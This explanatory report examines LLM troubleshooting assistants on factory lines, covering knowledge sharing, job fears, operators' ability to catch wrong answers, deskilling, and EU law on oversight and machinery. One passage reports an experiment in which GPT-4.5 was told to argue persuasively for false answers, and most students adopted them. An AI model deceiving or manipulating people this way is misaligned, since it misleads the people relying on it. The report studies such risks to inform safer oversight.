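
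Managers also wanted detailed reports and regular use of the assistant, while operators wanted short exchanges and to use it only when necessary. The researchers eventually concentrated on faults and left out the fine-tuning of machines, because everyone could see the benefit of solving faults faster. This made the assistant easier to accept, but it excluded knowledge that the researchers consider extremely valuable to factories.

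### What experts give and what they get back

A fault report takes up its author's time and mostly benefits other people. Suppose that a report takes *w* minutes to write, the fault returns *n* times, and the report saves *s* minutes each time. The plant gains time if

n × s > w

A plant can benefit from fault reports that no individual has a reason to write. In an invented example, a report takes 15 minutes to write, and the fault returns 20 times but takes five minutes less to fix each time, which saves the plant 100 minutes. The writer already knows the fix, so they gain little from the report except a reminder if they forget it. Kernan Freire and colleagues suggest setting priorities, so that experts put the most effort into recurring, costly faults that only one person can solve.

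Someone has to write new entries, expert operators have to approve them, and someone has to correct old ones when a machine changes. One operator said uploading documents was not their responsibility. The operators most willing to share were experts who already trained novices as part of their job, perhaps because a written answer could save them from explaining the same fault again.

In workshops with 23 managers of German firms, Finkel and Wurster collected 71 answers about what makes it hard to capture production workers' know-how. Thirty concerned social factors, such as motivation and fear of losing relevance, and 27 concerned technology. One participant wrote, "People keep their knowledge to stay indispensable". Of all the barriers, participants discussed the question of what a worker gains by sharing the most, though these views of workers' motives are managers' guesses.

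Two experiments asked workers directly, though neither focused on factories. In *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (Song, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), 61 professionals in management, sales, marketing and human resources completed a simulated task from their field. An LLM extracted reusable knowledge from their work, and the researchers then asked participants whether their organisation could reuse it. Of the 30 who were told that AI systems would use the material, 23 agreed (77 percent), compared with 30 of the 31 who were told that human professionals would (97 percent). The difference is statistically significant but depends on the answers of a few people. Those asked about AI worried more about losing control and being replaced.

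A shop-floor assistant falls between the experiment's two conditions, because software processes the expert's report but a colleague acts on it. Operators may therefore be more willing to contribute to an assistant for their own team than to a system that runs the line by itself. Participants in the experiment also expected to share more if they received credit, though some preferred to remain anonymous. The Delft team had agreed to keep contributors anonymous, which protects operators who report their own mistakes but rules out crediting anyone by name for a good fix.

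*Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025), an early draft, describes an experiment in which 1,039 employed Americans watched a video about what AI can do at work. One randomly chosen group also learned that employers can train such systems on data from monitoring their staff. Among participants with useful work information in private messages or AI chats, this group was about 6 percent less willing to share any of it with their employer. The group was also 10 percent more likely to accept a pay cut in return for a ban on monitoring individual work. These effects are modest and mostly concern what people said they would do, but they suggest that workers become more guarded when they learn how their data could be used.

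Cullen and colleagues also built a mathematical model in which holding back is rational. Workers contribute knowledge in a first period and bargain over pay in a second. In a simplified version with one worker, pay in the second period is

pay = b × (k − a)

where *k* is what the expert's work is worth to the firm, *a* is what the firm could get in the same job from an AI system trained on the expert's earlier contributions, perhaps with a novice using it, and *b* is the expert's share of the difference. Suppose that an expert's work is worth €200 a shift and the expert gets half, or €100. If the assistant enables a novice to do work worth €120, the expert can bargain only over the remaining €80 and gets €40.

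Seventy percent of the informed group wanted the right to sell their own work data, but in the model, selling individually can backfire. If two operators both know how to free a jammed turntable, the firm needs to buy from only one of them, so neither can ask for much. Workers do better if they own the data collectively, because the firm can't play them off against each other.

The model fits poorly in factories where a collective agreement sets wages. Letting colleagues look up an expert's fixes won't lower the expert's pay there, though the expert may lose status or become easier to replace. The model also implies that experts close to retirement have the least reason to withhold what they know, since they will hardly negotiate pay again. That would help companies whose main concern is losing knowledge when experts retire, but nobody has tested this implication with operators.

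Evidence from other workplaces is mixed on whether experts benefit from AI assistants. In a study of customer-support staff summarised in The Bulwark's *An Unexpected Role for AI in the Workplace*, an assistant raised the productivity of the least skilled by 35 percent but did nothing for the most skilled, and may have slightly slowed them down. If operators are similar, the experts who contribute most to the tool would gain least from it. But HCL Review's *Grounded GenAI Rewires Work* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 316 employees in which specialists became more sought after once staff had an AI system customised with the firm's knowledge. Experts might welcome this recognition, or find that it brings more interruptions.

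Employers could also reward employees for contributing their knowledge to AI systems. *Creating AI Coworkers* (Cullen), a registered trial, is testing this at a large consulting firm until July 2027. Employees can train AI agents on their own knowledge, and a randomly chosen half receive credit for it through recognition, visibility and promotion opportunities.

### Fear for jobs, mostly reported by managers

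Much of the evidence on job fears in factories comes from people who manage operators or advise their employers. Countryman, Oosterhuis and colleagues (2026), in *The Best Manufacturers Build AI with Workers, Not for Them*, report that 46 percent of 552 factory leaders consider employees' fear of job loss a serious concern. This figure measures leaders' concern, which may differ from how many workers fear losing their jobs. In *Company perspectives of generative artificial intelligence in industrial work* (2025), seven representatives speaking for three industrial companies were positive about generative AI but raised concerns about trust, safety and acceptance.

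Countryman and colleagues also collected video diaries from 85 frontline workers in six industries over seven weeks. They report deep distrust of both the tools and the organisations introducing them, and say that more than three-quarters of participants were dissatisfied with their training. One line worker said that as automation spreads, "it's not always clear what decisions we're still responsible for". The diaries are among the few sources in which frontline workers describe their experiences in their own words. But the study is internal and unpublished, it covers new technology in general, and its authors work for Accenture, a consultancy that advises companies on introducing such technology.

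A promise to protect jobs might reduce workers' fear if they believe it. Ad Hoc News reports that the works council of the vehicle maker MAN won a union award in June 2026 for a group-wide agreement that AI should ease employees' work, not make them redundant. The award reflects the union's approval of the terms, but it is not evidence of whether operators at MAN now use AI more readily.

### Is early involvement proven to work?

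Employers and unions both recommend involving workers early. A German employers' guide, BDA's *Generative KI auf dem Shopfloor* (2025), has a chapter on it, and so does Fraunhofer IAO's *Gute Arbeit mit KI* (2026), a position paper written with the service-sector union ver.di. CHRO Association's *A Toolkit for Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany* (2026), a guide for human resources executives, also asserts that works councils that help introduce AI report higher acceptance, but this claim needs supporting data before it can be treated as a finding. The managers in the German workshops gave the idea little attention, as only two of their 34 tips for other companies concerned involving workers in the design.

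SEISMEC, an EU-funded project on human-centred industry, may eventually provide better evidence. Its researchers Siobhán O'Neill, Padraigh Jarvis and Ken Brown propose that fairness, trust and understanding of how the AI works influence one another and together affect whether workers accept it. According to the project's *Why trust in Workplace AI cannot be built on performance alone* (2026), workers may doubt even an accurate system if they can't tell whether its decisions are fair or how to challenge them. For an operator's assistant, fairness might mean that managers never use the operator's questions in performance reviews. The researchers have yet to test their framework.

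The project's guidebook on worker participation has also not yet been evaluated. SEISMEC (2025) based it on earlier literature, expert interviews and consultations with 16 companies. TNO (2026), a Dutch research organisation, lists 17 pilots in 14 countries that are introducing new technology. These pilots could show whether participation works in practice, especially if some comparable sites introduce the same tool without worker participation. Otherwise, a good result would be hard to interpret, because companies that consult their workers may have had better relations with them from the start.

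The closest thing to a test so far is an OECD experiment in three German firms. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) reports that consulting workers preserved the productivity gains and improved job quality. This is encouraging, but better job quality is not the same as greater acceptance of a tool, and neither shows whether operators follow its correct answers and reject its wrong ones.

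Countryman and colleagues, who are consultants, describe a food-processing plant where operators helped develop a dashboard that recommended when to adjust the line. Within weeks, yield improved and acceptance rose. The consultants credit the operators' involvement and the training on the line. But the tool also apparently reduced waste, which could have won people over by itself. Without a comparison, nobody can tell which of these mattered.

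The Delft study has a similar limitation, because it observed the conditions for acceptance together and did not vary them. Kernan Freire and colleagues found most operators open to new tools if management involved them, the benefit was clear and the company invested enough to make the tool reliable. The sticker also shows that approval by a works council and most of the workforce doesn't guarantee everyone's consent.

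The timing of the approval may have been part of the problem. The works council took part only at the start, when many details were still vague, and many operators fully understood the assistant only once they saw it running. German works councils have a say over systems that can monitor behaviour or performance (Covington, 2026), but they can use this power well only if they know what the tool will record. The research project HUMAINE has developed a model works agreement on AI with a castings manufacturer, a machine builder and an IT company, which other councils can use as a starting point.

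The metalworkers' union IG Metall took a different approach when it introduced AI for its own staff. According to Neue Narrative's *Wie die IG Metall KI-Nutzung eingeführt hat, ohne die Belegschaft zu verunsichern*, employees first tried the tools together in a protected setting, and binding rules followed. One case can't show that this order raises acceptance, and union staff work at desks. In a factory, though, a similar trial would let operators see what the assistant stores about them before their works council decides who may read it.

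## Can an operator be relied on to catch the assistant's mistakes?

An operator can catch some of an assistant's mistakes, but a plant can't count on one person to catch them all, especially a novice working alone. Nobody has measured how many of an LLM assistant's wrong answers operators catch on a production line. The evidence comes from older research on automation, a simulated control room, and experiments in which students and other volunteers took advice from an LLM.

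### What it takes to catch a wrong answer

Suppose the turntable on a filling line jams. The assistant explains how to free it but omits the instruction to isolate the power first, because the software separated the warning from the steps when it split up the manual. To catch the omission, an operator needs a reason to doubt the answer, enough knowledge to judge it, time to check, and a source that doesn't share the assistant's error. They also need the authority to reject the answer and leave the line stopped until somebody has confirmed the procedure.

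An experienced operator on the day shift may have all of these. They have freed the turntable before and remember isolating it, so an answer that omits this step looks incomplete to them. They can ask a colleague at the next machine, and the shift lead can approve the delay.

A novice alone on the night shift probably lacks most of them. The answer reads just like the correct ones the assistant gave earlier, so nothing prompts doubt. The novice has never freed the turntable, and the passage displayed beneath the answer has the same gap as the answer. The full manual contains the warning, but only someone who suspects a step is missing would look for it while the line is down. The novice may be allowed to keep the line stopped, yet hesitate to do so when their only reason is a doubt they can't explain.

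Staff in the detergent plants nevertheless expected beginners to benefit most from an assistant. They may be right, because beginners have the most to learn from a correct answer. But their lack of knowledge also makes it hard for them to check whether an answer is correct.

### Why people stop checking

Engineers usually automate a task because a machine does it better than a person, and then ask a person to check that the machine does it properly. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) pointed out this contradiction in process plants and aircraft cockpits. If a computer weighs more information than a person can, the person can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable, which is why Bainbridge wrote that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task."

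Operators with an LLM assistant are better off in one respect, since they can often check its answer against the machine in front of them. But Bainbridge also argued that automatic systems should make their failures obvious, and an LLM's wrong answers are as fluent as its right ones.

Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't stay alert for more than about half an hour when watching a source on which very little happens. Making them write a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. The half-hour limit hardly applies to an operator who asks the assistant a question, because they aren't watching a screen for hours. It would apply to a shift lead whose job was to check hundreds of the assistant's answers for the occasional bad one.

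Bainbridge also observed that people don't monitor a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time, and this point fits the operator better. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on this problem in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and found that complacency, meaning too little checking of an automated system, occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and practice alone doesn't eliminate it. An operator who is clearing a jam, watching a second machine and answering the phone is working under these conditions.

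Parasuraman and Manzey also examined automation bias, the tendency to let an automated aid replace one's own search for information. It leads to errors of commission, such as following a wrong instruction to raise the pressure, and errors of omission, such as never looking at a blocked drain because the assistant didn't list it as a possible cause. Omissions are probably harder to catch, since the answer contains no false sentence to arouse suspicion.

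Checking also takes effort that the operator may need elsewhere. Bainbridge mentions a study in which a computer aid made performance worse, because operators made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer added to their workload. Operators don't always defer to automation. At one automated plant Bainbridge knew of, managers had to be present at night or the operators would switch the process to manual.

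### AI advice in a simulated control room

The experiments closest to factory work used a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) describes 92 participants, with an average age of 25. Most were master's students in chemical engineering, so they resemble newly hired control-room operators more than experienced ones. In two scenarios, participants had to restore the pressure in a methanol tank after the nitrogen supply failed. In the third, many alarms went off at once, and participants had to keep a reactor from overheating until a field operator could repair the cooling system.

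The researchers formed four groups of 23. The first worked with unfiltered alarms and paper procedures, and the second had a system that prioritised the alarms. The other two also had procedures on the screen, and one of them received advice from an AI. Prioritising the alarms seems to have helped when there were many, as the second group made fewer errors than the first in the third scenario (p = 0.034). This was one of about 30 comparisons, though, so it may be a chance finding. Moving the procedures to the screen changed little.

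*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) compared the two groups that had on-screen procedures, each with about two dozen people. The AI was not an LLM. A probabilistic model of the plant identified the fault and picked out the relevant steps, and a second model suggested an exact setting. If that setting fell outside the first model's safe range, the screen showed only the range.

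Participants with the AI reacted faster, opened fewer process displays and had fewer alarms than those without it. But the plant's final condition was about the same in both groups, and the team's analyses differ on which group performed better overall. The AI also reduced participants' workload and their awareness of the state of the plant. (The abstract mentions increased awareness, but the comparison between the groups shows lower awareness with the AI.) Lower awareness matters for catching mistakes because an operator who has opened fewer displays has seen less that could contradict the AI's advice.

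The experiment did not test whether participants would notice bad advice. Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's suggestions as optimal and counted any departure from them as the participant's error. Eye tracking showed that some people followed only the AI, others relied on the standard procedures, and a few compared the two. A wrong suggestion would have been most dangerous for the first group.

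### Wrong answers from an LLM

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) repeatedly gave people bad advice. In their first experiment, 123 undergraduates answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. Students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, the model always argued against the student's original answer.

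| Model's record in the first four conversations | Students who adopted its answer in the fifth | Average reliability rating (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 4.1 |
| Right half the time | 80% | 3.9 |
| Always wrong | 61% | 2.5 |

Students whose model had always been wrong knew it was unreliable, as their ratings show. The instructions had also warned everyone that the adviser might be wrong and told them to think critically. Even so, 61 percent of the students with this model adopted its fifth answer. One reason is that the researchers had picked a question the student felt unsure about, and they estimate that about 40 percent of students would have switched by chance. Operators, too, mostly ask about things they are unsure of.

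Students accepted false answers even more often when the model had a good record. In the fifth conversation, the model argued for a false answer with about half the students. After four correct answers, 23 of 24 students accepted the false one, compared with 15 of 21 when the model had been right only half the time. The groups are small, but the difference is in the direction Bainbridge's argument would suggest.

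Caution also depended on feedback. Across their experiments, Jones and colleagues found that people who learned the correct answers followed a helpful model 67 percent of the time and an unhelpful one 21 percent. People who got no feedback did not learn which model to trust, and followed the helpful one 38 percent of the time and the unhelpful one 48 percent.

Operators get feedback on only some of the assistant's answers. If the assistant names the wrong cause of a stoppage, the line stays stopped and the operator finds out within minutes. If it recommends a pressure that wears out a seal over several weeks, nobody may ever connect the resulting leak with that recommendation. Experience on the line can therefore teach operators to distrust bad troubleshooting advice without making them warier of bad settings.

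In the fourth experiment, people followed LLM advisers more often than human ones (83 versus 65 percent). If operators respond similarly, those who say they would rather ask a colleague could still find the assistant more persuasive once they ask it.

These percentages probably overstate the danger in a factory. The researchers told GPT-4.5 to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to give false information, while a shop-floor assistant's mistakes are accidental. The students also couldn't look anything up, and they had answered only about half of the questions correctly on their own. An operator can inspect the machine and usually knows something about it.

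Yet an LLM can mislead people without arguing hard. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), participants got only about 25 percent of questions right when the LLM's answer was wrong. They were slightly more confident on those questions than when the LLM was right. They also asked follow-up questions less often (29 against 34 percent of the time) and spent eight seconds less on each question. This may be because the wrong answers matched their intuition. An operator who already suspects a dirty sensor may likewise see no reason to question an assistant that gives the same diagnosis.

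Confident wording adds to the problem. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), bilingual participants saw the beginning of an LLM's answer and said whether they would rely on it or look up the answer themselves. The risk of relying on a confidently worded wrong answer was high, and nearly 1.6 times as high in Japanese as in English. A plant whose operators use the assistant in several languages therefore can't assume that test results from one language apply to the whole crew.

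People resist wrong answers to some extent. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), an experiment with GPT-3.5, participants moved less towards the LLM's guess when it was wrong than when it was right. But the experiment found no evidence that people using the LLM were more accurate than the LLM alone, perhaps because they also resisted some correct guesses. Participants who saw arguments for both possible answers did better when the LLM's guess was wrong. Most assistants give a single fluent answer, so the operator has no opposing argument to compare it with.

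### How many errors get through

A plant needs to know how many wrong answers its operators act on, which depends on both the assistant and the people checking it. If operators receive *N* answers a week and a share *e* of them is wrong, then

wrong answers acted on = N × e × (1 − c₁) × (1 − c₂)

where *c*₁ is the share of errors that operators catch and *c*₂ is the share of the remaining errors that a second checker catches. All the numbers in this table are invented, and each row assumes 200 answers a week.

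| | Wrong answers | Operators catch | Second checker catches | Acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% wrong, operators catch 60% | 10 | 6 | – | 4 |
| Same, with an independent second checker who catches 60% | 10 | 6 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Same, but the second checker consults the same outdated manual | 10 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| 2.5% wrong, operators catch 20% | 5 | 1 | – | 4 |
| 1% wrong, operators catch 20% | 2 | 0.4 | – | 1.6 |

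A second checker helps only if they can catch errors that the first person missed. If the operator approves an outdated pressure setting because it matches the manual, a shift lead who checks the same manual will approve it too, but a mechanic who remembers replacing the valve might notice the error. Two signatures on a form are therefore weak evidence of safety unless the signers used different information.

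A better model also helps less than its error rate suggests if people check it less. In the example, suppose the error rate falls from 5 to 1 percent, but the share of errors that operators catch falls from 60 to 20 percent. The model then gives four fifths fewer wrong answers, but the number that operators act on falls only from 4 to 1.6 a week. If they still caught 60 percent, it would fall to 0.8. Halving the error rate to 2.5 percent would leave the number at 4 if the share caught fell to 20 percent. Nobody knows how far that share would fall in a real plant.

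Operators could have a sensible reason to check less. Suppose they also reject 5 percent of the correct answers. If the assistant's error rate is 5 percent, they would reject 6 wrong answers and 9.5 correct ones each week, so about four in ten rejections would be justified. If the error rate is 1 percent and operators catch only 20 percent of errors, they would reject 0.4 wrong answers and 9.9 correct ones, so only about one rejection in 26 would be justified. People whose doubts nearly always prove unfounded are likely to stop acting on them.

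Researchers could plant errors in the assistant's answers and measure the share that operators catch. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes a laboratory experiment of this kind. Participants had a search engine beside the chat window, and the researchers examined how much of the planted misinformation ended up in the participants' finished work. In a factory, the equivalent of the finished work would be the setting that the operator finally enters.

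### When the experts have retired

An operator's ability to catch errors may change after a few years with an assistant. Bainbridge argued that people learn by trying things and seeing the result, and that they remember the knowledge they use often. An operator who follows advice gets no practice in working out the answer. Bainbridge also reported a concern that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations of operators could not be expected to have.

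LLM assistants could repeat this pattern. An operator with 25 years' experience can spot the missing isolation step because they learned the job without an assistant. A novice who gets each fix from the assistant may learn that the fix works but not why, and so may not recognise when it won't.

The loss would also affect the knowledge base. Once the experts who check new fault reports retire, their replacements will have learned much of what they know from the assistant. They may approve a report because it agrees with what the assistant taught them, in which case the second check in the calculation above is no longer independent.

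*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few studies to measure skill loss after the introduction of AI. It compared colonoscopies that experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland performed without AI, before and after the centres began using AI to highlight suspicious growths. In the three months before the introduction, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of 648 patients.

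Chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop of six percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points). But the researchers compared two periods and did not assign patients at random, so a different mix of patients or a heavier workload could account for part of it. The task also differs from an operator's. An endoscopist searches a moving image for small shapes while the AI marks them continuously, whereas an operator might consult an assistant a few times a shift. The study is a reason to test whether operators' skills decline, but not a basis for estimating by how much.

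It also involved doctors who already had the skill, while the greater worry in factories is that novices will never acquire it. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani, Sungu and colleagues, 2025) is more relevant to novices. It reports an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey, some of whom practised mathematics with GPT-4. Students with an ordinary chat version did 48 percent better in practice than students without AI, but 17 percent worse in a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. School mathematics is very different from freeing a turntable, but the result suggests that how an assistant helps novices may matter more than whether they use one.

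Skills should fade more slowly where operators keep using them. Bainbridge noted that frequent alarms give operators plenty of practice, and frequent stoppages like those on the detergent lines should do the same. Operators there will probably stay good at handling common faults but are more likely to lose the ability to handle rare ones, which may also be the least documented.

### Does naming an overseer make a plant safer?

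Some critics think that putting a person in charge of checking an AI mainly determines who gets the blame. Elish (2019) calls that person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open while a light in the control room suggested it was closed, yet much of the blame fell on the operators.

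*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight they require. Green argues that the policies also do harm, because they make flawed algorithms look safe enough to use. The review covers public officials, not factory staff, but a plant could make the same mistake. If a novice is injured while freeing the turntable, the company could point to an on-screen notice to verify every answer, even though the people who set up the software and maintained the manuals had far more control over the error.

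*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines effective oversight by four conditions, each necessary and together sufficient: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) quotes this definition. At the turntable, causal power means being able to leave the line stopped, and epistemic access means being able to find out that a step is missing. Self-control means being alert and free enough to act on one's own judgement, which is difficult at four in the morning with another machine to watch.

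Operators need fitting intentions to catch mistakes, and this requirement is easy to overlook. An operator can have the knowledge, time and authority to reject an answer but still want it to be right, because management judges the shift by its output. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* acknowledges that designers can't rule out such conflicts of interest, although they can make the role more motivating.

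The definition shows what a plant would have to provide, but not how often plants provide it. The Siemens inspectors who saw a heatmap probably came close to meeting all four conditions. They knew the products, could examine the marked spot, and overruled nearly all the AI's wrong predictions. The novice on the night shift lacks at least epistemic access. Elish, Green, and Sterz and colleagues could all agree that making this person responsible for the assistant's errors adds no safety.

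The remaining disagreement is about whether organisations can create the right conditions often enough, and who has to prove that they have. Green wants that proof before an organisation uses an algorithm. For a shop-floor assistant, this would mean testing whether the people on each shift notice wrong answers. Without this test, a plant has no basis for counting a novice on the night shift as a safeguard.

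## What do the law and safety standards require?

EU law does not require most factories to test whether operators notice an assistant's wrong answers. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has detailed rules on human oversight, but they cover only systems it classifies as high-risk. An assistant that looks up manuals usually isn't high-risk. As of December 2026, the oversight rules are also not yet in force. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them and left AI in machinery mostly to separate machinery law.

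| Rule | When it applies |
|---|---|
| AI literacy (Article 4 of the AI Act) | Since 2 February 2025, in a weaker form since 27 July 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation | From 20 January 2027 |
| High-risk AI for listed uses, such as evaluating workers | From 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | From 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |
| AI requirements that the Commission must add to the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |

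The new duties do not apply to high-risk systems that are on the market before the relevant date unless their design changes significantly. It is unclear whether replacing an assistant's language model would count as a significant change.

### When an assistant counts as high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its purpose. To qualify through its product, the system must be a regulated product, such as a machine, or a safety component of one. The product must also require a third-party conformity assessment, which is a check by an independent body before sale.

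The Omnibus narrowed the first condition. A component now counts as a safety component only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance or performance optimisation do not qualify, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples of what counts as a safety component. A camera system that detects a person in a robot cell and stops the robot is a safety component because of its purpose. Software that optimises combustion in a gas appliance to save energy is also one if its failure could produce carbon monoxide. Software that only plans heating times is not, because the worst result is a cold room or a higher bill. The guidelines are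 not binding and predate the Omnibus. According to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

An assistant that only searches manuals is intended to help users and usually isn't part of a machine. Its answers can still be dangerous, for instance if it explains how to free a jammed turntable but doesn't mention isolating the power. Under the draft guidelines, an incorrect output can count as a failure, and enabling a hazardous operation can count as endangerment. Add-ons and remote services can also qualify, so a separate app isn't automatically exempt. But the rules would apply only if the assistant were a component of the turntable's machine and that machine needed third-party assessment. Few manual look-up tools are likely to meet both conditions.

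The second route depends on the tool's purpose, and the same tool could easily become high-risk this way. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, lists high-risk uses in employment, including monitoring and evaluating workers' performance and behaviour, and allocating tasks based on their behaviour or personal traits. An assistant that rated operators by how often they asked for help would fall under the first of these uses, even if it otherwise only looked up grease temperatures.

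A manager who reads the chat log without an AI-generated rating of operators is not using AI to evaluate anyone, although data protection law and works council agreements may restrict reading the log. If a factory buys a tool for searching manuals and repurposes it to rank operators, the factory takes on the legal duties of the provider, the company that develops or sells the tool.

These duties would still apply if a shift lead approved the ratings. The European Commission states in the draft that a provider cannot exempt a system simply by requiring human involvement. The duties would also apply if the job were split between several AI agents, because agents that jointly serve a high-risk purpose count as one system.

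### What the AI Act asks of providers and employers

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, according to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Providers must enable overseers to understand the system's limitations, notice malfunctions, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. These measures must be in proportion to the risk and to how independently the system acts.

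Suppose an assistant rates an operator as slow to learn. The shift lead who oversees the assistant would need to know what the rating is based on. If it is based only on how many questions the operator asks, an operator whose machine keeps breaking down will score badly through no fault of their own. The shift lead must be able to see this and discard the rating.

Article 14 also requires providers to help overseers remain aware of automation bias. This is sensible but may achieve little, since most of the students in the experiment by Jones and colleagues adopted bad advice despite a warning. The article requires a second person to confirm the output only for remote biometric identification, so this requirement does not apply to troubleshooting.

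Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system, which in a factory means the employer. The text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page requires them to:

- follow the provider's instructions for use;
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- make sure that any input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative;
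- monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and report serious incidents;
- keep the automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise;
- inform affected workers and their representatives before using the system at work.

An employer therefore could not simply name the novice on the night shift as the overseer. But Article 26 does not require the employer to measure how many errors the chosen person catches. The duty to keep logs may also worry operators who fear surveillance.

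The duty to inform workers does not give them a veto. The Act leaves existing rights to information and consultation in place (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 92*), and EU countries may also keep or introduce laws that are more favourable to workers. A German works council's say over monitoring systems therefore doesn't depend on whether an assistant is high-risk. According to the Austrian regulator RTR, workers also have a right to an explanation of decisions based on the output of most listed high-risk systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the worker considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. An operator who lost a promotion because of the assistant's rating could presumably use this right.

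For an ordinary assistant, the AI literacy duty in Article 4 matters more, because it does not depend on high-risk status. Providers and deployers originally had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since the Omnibus, they only have to take measures to support its development and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The measures must still take account of people's experience and where they will use the system. For operators who use an assistant to clear jams, training in how to recognise answers that rely on outdated manuals or omit steps would fit the duty better than a general talk about chatbots.

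### What changes for machinery

The Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive and mostly binds manufacturers. If a control system learns or acts with some autonomy, they must design it so that the machine stays within its defined task and movement space and people can correct it at any time. Software-based safety systems must be able to record data about their safety decisions. Safety components that perform their function through self-evolving machine learning need an independent assessment. It is debatable whether this requirement covers a language model that stops learning before installation.

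A factory also legally becomes a manufacturer if it modifies a machine, physically or digitally, in a way the original manufacturer did not plan, and the change creates a hazard or increases a risk so much that the machine needs significant new protective measures. Connecting an AI agent to a filling machine's controls could therefore make the factory responsible for proving that the modified machine is safe.

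Before the Omnibus, high-risk AI in machinery would have had to satisfy both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, which legislators considered an unnecessary overlap. The only parts of the AI Act that now apply to such systems are the classification rule, a provision on real-world testing and some closing provisions. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, says the change allows for "the exclusion of the technical obligations" in the Act.

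The European Commission must replace those obligations by adding AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation. The additions must reflect the Act's design requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, and its provisions on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. Until these additions apply, manufacturers have only the Regulation's existing requirements to work with. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises them to assess risks using current technical standards even before harmonised standards exist, and to consider the state of science and technology.

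The list of provisions that the Commission must carry over omits Article 26. Manufacturers will have to ensure that people can oversee high-risk AI in a machine, but no equivalent rule will require employers to assign a competent person with enough authority to oversee it, or to tell workers about the AI. Read literally, the Omnibus also removes the literacy duty for high-risk AI in machinery but keeps it for a harmless tool for searching manuals. Employers' general duties to assess risks, provide safe equipment and train workers still protect operators, but the AI-specific duties are weakest for employers whose AI is part of a machine's safety.

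### Why protective functions stay independent of the AI

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control system responding correctly, for instance by stopping a machine when somebody opens a guard. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report also known as TR 5469, describes three ways AI can be involved. AI can form part of a safety function, engineers can use AI to develop one, or a safety function without AI can protect people from equipment that AI controls. The third is the most relevant to LLM assistants.

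Suppose an agent adjusts a filling machine 20 times a day and one adjustment in 1,000 is dangerous. That makes one dangerous adjustment every 50 days. If a separate limiter fails to block one dangerous adjustment in 1,000, the average time until one gets through is

50 days × 1,000 = 50,000 days, or about 137 years

These numbers are invented, and the calculation works only if the agent and the limiter fail independently. If both take the maximum speed from the same product file, an error in the file makes both fail. If shared errors like this caused one in ten of the dangerous adjustments, one would get past the limiter about every 500 days. So besides being a separate device, the limiter needs its own source for the speed limit and, ideally, its own sensor.

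The difficulty of testing an LLM is another reason to keep it out of the protective function. To show with 95 percent confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 demands, engineers need about 3,000 representative tests without a failure. They can rely less on such tests for a simple limiter because they can analyse its few parts and ways of failing. An LLM can respond differently to a small change in wording, so it is hard to know which 3,000 tests would be representative. An update to the model could also make the results obsolete.

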